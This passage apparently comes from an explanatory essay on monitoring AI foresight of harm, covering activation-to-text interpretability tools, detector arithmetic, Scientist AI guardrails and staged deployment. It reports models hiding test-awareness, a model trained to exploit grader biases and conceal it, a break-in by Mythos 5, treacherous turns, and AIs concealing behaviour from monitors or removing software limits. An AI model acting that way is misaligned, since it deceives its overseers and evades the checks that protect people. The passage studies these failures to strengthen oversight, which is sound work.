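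*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) proposes training a model under many levels of oversight quality and telling it which level applies. When people use the model, they ask it to behave as it would for an ideal evaluator. The proposal relies on earlier evidence that models often have relevant knowledge before they express it reliably. For example, they can estimate whether their own answers are likely to be correct. The proposal also requires the model to understand an ideal evaluator as someone who knows the truth, not just someone harder to fool than the evaluators it has met.

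### Turning internal activity into text

Researchers who want to know what a model expects can read its chain of thought, but models are becoming better at working without one. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning less useful for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Partly for this reason, Anthropic's interpretability team has shifted from trying to explain neural networks completely to working on safety tools that could be useful within 18 months. Google DeepMind's team made a similar change a year earlier and explained it in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

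Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes one such tool. It translates a model's activations (the lists of numbers the model computes between reading and writing) into English. One copy of the model receives an activation and writes a description of it. Another copy receives only the description and tries to reconstruct the activation. Training rewards the pair for an accurate reconstruction, so the description has to carry information about the activation. The reward doesn't require the description to be true or even readable, but the researchers first train both copies on ordinary summaries, and the descriptions stay readable afterwards.

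Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, tested whether the descriptions capture anything that affects behaviour. They used the task in which a user asks for an odd number while a stray block of data rewards even ones. Claude Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, but the descriptions of its activations did. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions, converted the edited text back into activation values, and used the difference the edit made to adjust the model's activations. The model then gave odd numbers much more often. However, the original behaviour was fragile, and the researchers could not reproduce it in the public version of the model.

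The tool has also found suspicions that models did not write down. In a test of whether Claude would take destructive actions while coding, the tool's descriptions indicated 16% of the time that Claude suspected it was being tested, although it never wrote this. The figure was 26% on a standard set of software tasks and below 1% in ordinary conversations. These percentages help compare situations, but they don't measure how strongly Claude believed it was being tested.

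A more demanding trial used a model that researchers had trained to exploit an automated grader's known biases and to conceal that it was doing so. The training gave the model dozens of odd habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, and an AI auditor had to discover the motive behind them. Without seeing the data that had instilled the motive, the auditor succeeded in 12% to 15% of attempts with the tool and in less than 3% without it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues interpret this as eliciting the model's latent knowledge. But a version of the tool trained on a later layer of the network picked up only individual biases, not the model's awareness that it was exploiting a grader.

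The tool's descriptions of the model can be wrong. In one test, the model was completing a rhyme about a man who grabs a carrot, and the description quoted a line about a white jacket that appeared nowhere in the text. Researchers can check a quotation against the text, but they can't check a claim about what the model believes that way. They trust general themes more than details, give more weight to claims that recur, and try to confirm claims by other methods.

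The tool might also infer more than the activation contains. It is a copy of a capable model, so it can draw on general knowledge of rivers. Given an activation about opening the gates during a snowmelt, it might write that the town will flood, even if the dam AI had never considered the town. This would be a useful warning, but it would not show that the dam AI foresaw the flood. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues raise the possibility that a model holds some information in a form it can't put into words, in which case the tool might miss a prediction that is in the activation.

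The tool generates about 500 tokens, or fragments of text, for each activation, so applying it to every position in a text of more than about 10,000 tokens is impractical. The researchers usually sampled 50 positions in a model's response. In a test about blackmail, the sample missed some suspicions that the model had stated elsewhere in the same response. The timing of the samples would also have mattered in the break-in by Mythos 5, because the model's answers about possible harm changed during the run.

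By December 2026 Anthropic was basing some of its production monitors on tools that turn activations into text, but Lindsey does not consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. An alarm from such a monitor is also easier to interpret than silence. If a monitor finds no prediction of a flood, the AI may not have made one, or the monitor may have missed it. *Whatever the Odds* (Henry, 2026) quotes Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who is optimistic that interpretability can demonstrate misalignment but thinks that "failure to do so tells us little".

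### How many harmful plans would a detector catch?

An invented example shows how these two problems combine. Suppose an AI produces 100 harmful plans and foresees the harm in 70 of them. A detector that reads its internal activity catches 90% of those 70, which is 63. It misses the other 7 and all 30 plans whose harm the AI did not foresee, leaving 37 for other measures to stop.

| Harmful plans the AI foresees | Share of those the detector catches | Plans that remain |
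|---|---|---|
| 70 | 90% | 37 |
| 70 | 100% | 30 |
| 90 | 90% | 19 |
| 70 | 15% | About 90 |

Even a perfect detector would leave 30 plans. If a better world model let the AI foresee 90 of the harms, the imperfect detector would leave only 19. So a more far-sighted AI can be easier to monitor, although it may also be better at carrying out harmful plans. The last row uses roughly the success rate of the auditor with Anthropic's tool. Discovering a hidden motive is a different task from spotting a harmful plan, but 90% is probably optimistic for present methods.

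The 7 missed plans could be more dangerous than the 30 the AI did not foresee, since an AI that knows about a harm can hide it. Shah and colleagues warn that penalising an AI for the plans a monitor catches could teach it to conceal bad behaviour instead of giving it up. If developers trained the AI this way, the detector would report fewer harmful plans whether or not the AI had become safer.

False alarms are another problem. Suppose the 100 harmful plans are scattered among a million, and the detector wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. It will raise 9,999 false alarms along with the 63 real ones, so only about one alarm in 160 will be real. The engineers would need a second, more careful check to separate the real alarms from the false ones, and they might become too used to dismissing alarms.

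### A separate predictor of harm

People could get a forecast from a separate system instead of looking for one inside the AI that acts. In 2025 Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and his colleagues proposed a "Scientist AI" that would try to explain the world without pursuing goals in it. It would generate theories to explain its observations, and answer questions with probabilities that reflect its uncertainty about which theory is right. One use would be as a guardrail for an AI agent. Before the agent acted, the Scientist AI would estimate the probability that the action would cause harm, and the guardrail would block the action if that probability exceeded a set limit.

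Suppose the dam AI is certain that the old map is right, but the Scientist AI gives a 10% probability to the theory that the town has removed its flood wall. Releasing the water has a 50% chance of flooding the town if the wall is gone and a 0.1% chance if it is still there. The overall probability of a flood is then estimated at 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.001, or about 5%. The guardrail blocks the release because this exceeds its 1% limit, even though the dam AI foresees no flood.

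This arrangement would also help with an AI that foresees harm and doesn't care, or one that talks itself out of its doubts. Mythos 5 had a task to finish when it lowered its estimate of the probability that its target was real. A predictor that gains nothing from the action would have no such reason to explain away the evidence. It is also meant to avoid becoming a human simulator, because it would aim to explain what people say rather than to please them. It is uncertain whether training can reliably produce such a system, for much the same reasons that it is hard to train a truthful reporter.

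If the predictor also fails to foresee the harm, the guardrail approves the action. In the example, a Scientist AI that did not account for a missing wall would estimate the risk at 0.1% and let the water through. Suppose the agent fails to foresee the harm in 30 of its 100 harmful plans, and the predictor would also miss 30. If their misses are independent, both will miss only about 9. If a company builds both systems from the same model and trains them on the same data, they might miss the same 30, and the predictor would catch none of the plans the agent missed.

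If the predictor considers many theories, they are less likely to all miss the same danger, but it can only average over the theories it has thought of. It could treat every unfamiliar situation as dangerous, like the robot that avoids lava it has never seen before. It would then also block a lot of harmless innovation.

The guardrail also depends on what people ask. An estimate of the chance that someone will drown doesn't cover a release that leaves farms without water in August. In the example of 100 companies that buy up farmland, a predictor that evaluated one purchase at a time could correctly approve every one, so somebody would have to ask about all the purchases together.

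### Different remedies for misalignment and mistakes

Shah and colleagues propose different measures depending on whether an AI is misaligned or has made a mistake. Against misalignment, they recommend two lines of defence. The first is to train the AI to have the right goals. This requires good oversight, so they suggest using AI to help people judge outputs they could not judge well alone. Developers would train the model on those judgements and look for the kinds of situation where it needs more of them.

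Developers use the second line of defence in case this training has failed. They limit the AI's access to important systems and monitor what it does, as a security department would with an employee who might be disloyal. They can do this without knowing what the AI wants.

Ordinary safety engineering is the right response to an AI's mistakes. Shah and colleagues list four measures: making the AI more capable, keeping it out of situations with extreme stakes, using shields that check whether an action is safe, and deploying it in stages. They expect these measures to work about as well for an AI's mistakes as for a person's.

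Greater capability would help the dam AI with the old map, because it might learn to check whether the wall was still standing. But if the AI foresaw the flood and gave it no weight, greater capability would not help, and might make the AI better at getting past the engineers. Developers who mistake misalignment for error could therefore make the problem worse. Anthropic's first account of its models' break-ins, which it later withdrew, shows how easily developers can make that mistake.

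A shield or limits on access can prevent harm whether or not the AI foresees it, but if the AI does not, the shield's designers have to. For example, if an AI controls a dam above a town, a shield that measures the river below the dam and closes the gates when the water gets too high would protect the town from either a careless AI or a confused one. A shield that checks only the pressure on the dam wall would protect the dam but could still let the town flood.

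### Measures that do not depend on the AI's foresight

With staged deployment, a company uses a system on a small scale and watches what happens before using it more widely. In the earlier example of 1,000 dams, each copy of the AI had an independent 1% chance per year of causing a flood. If the company starts with 10 dams, the chance of at least one flood in the first year is about 10%, and if it starts with 100, the chance is 63%. An early flood would be terrible for one town, but it could reveal the fault before the AI controlled the other dams.

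A trial is much less likely to reveal a fault that appears only when a once-in-a-century storm hits every dam. The chance of such a storm during the trial year is 1%, whether the company starts with 10 dams or 100. The engineers could simulate the storm if they thought of it. A trial also wouldn't expose an AI that behaved well until it controlled enough dams for a treacherous turn.

Staged deployment also depends on each stage resembling the next. Shah and colleagues assume that general AI capabilities will increase without large, sudden jumps as developers put in more computing power and research effort. They think developers who went in one step from today's chatbots to an AI that could do all human work would very probably overlook some major problem. Under this assumption, progress could still be fast in calendar time, which would leave people little time to learn from each stage.

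Limits on what a system can do protect people in more of these cases. If the gates physically can't release more water than the river can hold, they can't flood the town, whether the AI wants to drown people, doesn't care about them or doesn't know they exist. Unlike a limit on the AI's capability, this leaves it free to find better ways of running the turbines. But the company couldn't release more water in an emergency, when the dam itself might be about to fail.

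A limit written into software that the AI can edit is much weaker than a steel stop on the gate. An AI might remove a software limit without foreseeing any harm, simply because the limit reduces how much electricity it can generate.

People can also monitor a system's actions without knowing what it expects. The AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how well people can tell, from an AI's actions, outputs and other evidence, what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. The institute wants monitors to detect mistakes as well as unauthorised actions, and to trigger automatic safeguards or human review. It warns that some of the most useful techniques could become less effective as AI develops.

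Developers often build the monitors for their internal AI agents from their own models, so a monitor may share the agent's blind spots. *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) proposes that independent evaluators work inside AI companies and test the companies' safety claims. For example, a company might claim that its monitors cover every internal use of its agents, or that they would detect an agent running without permission. The first pilot, announced in 2026, is with OpenAI.

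Shah and colleagues recommend similar tests for safeguards against human misuse. They suggest using testers who didn't build the safeguards and giving them advantages a real attacker might lack, such as full knowledge of how the safeguards work. Independent testers are just as useful against harms that an AI doesn't foresee. A tester who lives below the dam might ask what happened to the flood wall, even if nobody at the company had thought to include the town in the AI's training.

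Outside testers can still miss a harm that takes longer to appear than the test lasts. If a new organism damages crops only after ten years, the AI, its monitors and the testers will all find nothing wrong in a one-year trial. A limit such as keeping the organism on an isolated site for longer could still help, but people would have to accept the delay without evidence that this particular organism was dangerous.
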